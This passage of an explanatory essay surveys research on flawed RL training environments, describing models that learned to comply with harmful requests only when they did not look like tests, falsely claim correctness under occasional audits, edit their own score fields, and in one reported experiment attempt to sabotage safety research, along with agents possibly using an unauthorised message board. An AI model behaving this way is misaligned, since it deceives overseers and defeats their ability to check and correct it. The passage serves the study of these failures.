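All these fine-tuning experiments train models on narrow data alone. Minder and colleagues (cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) argue that this is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless data. Developers seldom train a model only on bad advice and are more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident.

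### Flawed training environments

RL can do this whenever the scoring has a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four "vulnerability games", training environments with deliberate flaws. Nobody told the models to exploit the flaws. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains how the games work:

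- Harmful requests differ in style depending on whether they look like a test. Models learned to refuse in the test style and comply in the other.
- Models grade their own answers, with occasional audits. They learned to claim that they were right regardless.
- The score for a summary depends on how many words it shares with a reference text. Models learned to raise the overlap at the expense of quality.
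- Models submit code in a file that also contains a field for the score. They learned to change the score.

The second game shows how easily the incentive arises. Suppose that a model gets 1 point for claiming to be right, loses c points if an audit exposes a false claim, and gets nothing for admitting a mistake. If audits occur with probability a, a false claim earns on average

(1 − a) − a × c

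With an invented penalty of 2 points and audit rate of 10 per cent, a false claim earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, so RL will reinforce false claims. The average falls below zero only when audits cover more than a third of the answers. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on the task could improve. The ICML study found that ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or rose as the exploits became more common, and a developer watching only those scores would not notice the problem.

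Accounts of whether the habit spreads to other tasks have become more cautious. An earlier version from 2025, *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, covered five games and called the exploits "generalizable skills". IBM Research still describes them as broadly generalisable. The ICML version describes them as transferring in "structured but limited ways", and it deserves more weight because it is later and more specific. Models trained on a cheating model's outputs also picked up the exploits, which in several cases were harder to remove from models that had learned them through RL.

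Misbehaviour spread further in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as recounted by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Models were first given text about reward hacks, then trained with RL in environments where those hacks were possible. At about the time they learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. Changing the training prompts reduced this. In the general form of the technique, the prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to show it when not asked. This works much like the educational request for insecure code, because an exploit the user asked for is not an act against the user.

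### Instruction-following and cooperation as side effects

Training that improves a skill can also weaken instruction-following, as Fu and colleagues reported in 2025 for models trained to reason. This may happen because the reward ignores whether the model followed instructions. If RL on mathematics rewards only the final answer, a model is not penalised for ignoring a request to keep the solution short or to write it in French, and it may earn more reward by writing a longer solution if longer solutions are more often right. If so, a developer could avoid the loss by also rewarding the model for following instructions. OpenAI's training on ranked instructions showed that RL can reward both.

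OpenAI's later experiment doesn't test this directly, because both of its models had the same kind of RL for at least 95 per cent of their training. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same mathematics problems with the same instructions attached, and reward one copy only for correct answers and the other for both correct answers and following the instructions.

None of these experiments measured cooperation between agents. OpenAI's training conversations covered twelve fields, including games and multi-agent situations, and some of the traits, such as fairness between parties, are close to cooperation. But none of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues name measures whether agents share information or contribute to a common good. The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues tracked don't include cooperation either.

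The omission matters because OpenAI suspects that training its models to work together through an official tool contributed to the Hugging Face incident. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to work with others through the tool and a matched copy to do the same tasks alone. They could then put groups of each copy into Yadav and colleagues' simulated company to see whether cooperation had improved. They could also put groups of each into a sandbox with an unauthorised message board to see whether the agents used it.
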